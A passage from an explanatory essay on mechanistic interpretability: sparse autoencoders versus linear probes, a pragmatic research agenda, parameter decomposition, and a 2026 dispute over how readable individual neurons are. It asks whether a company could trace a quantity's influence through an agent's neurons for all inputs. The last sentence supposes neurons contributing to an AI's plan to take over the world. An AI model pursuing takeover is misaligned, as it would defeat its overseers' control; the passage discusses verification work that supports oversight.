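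In March 2025 his team reported that detectors built on sparse autoencoder features did worse than simple linear probes at recognising harmful requests of unfamiliar kinds, and it gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published in December, recommends choosing problems that matter for safety, measuring progress on tasks with a known answer, and trying the simplest method first. The best reason to work this way is quick feedback. A researcher who is reverse-engineering a model may not learn for years that the approach is failing, whereas one who tries to beat a linear probe finds out in weeks. The drawback is that no such task yet measures how well a method can show that something is absent on every input.

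*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, traces many of these failures to specific weaknesses in current methods, such as reconstruction errors and dictionaries that ignore the geometry of features, and calls for better foundations. If the failures come from how researchers break a network into parts, they are weak evidence about what better parts could do. This reasoning led to parameter decomposition.

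A dispute in October 2026 suggests how much the choice of parts to analyze could matter. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that neurons themselves are mostly readable and that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons from GPT-2 XL. His 2023 work had interpreted only 1.7%. Thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes a preliminary estimate of roughly 90% for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately, but warns that the two percentages don't measure the same thing.

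If Cammarata is right, the company could trace d's influence through the agent's own neurons. Without a transcoder, it would have no reconstruction error to bound and no replacement model to compare with the original. Attention would still vary with the prompt, and a claim for all inputs has to cover a neuron's weaker uses as well as its main meaning. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda thinks a complete picture will remain hard to guarantee. A neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.
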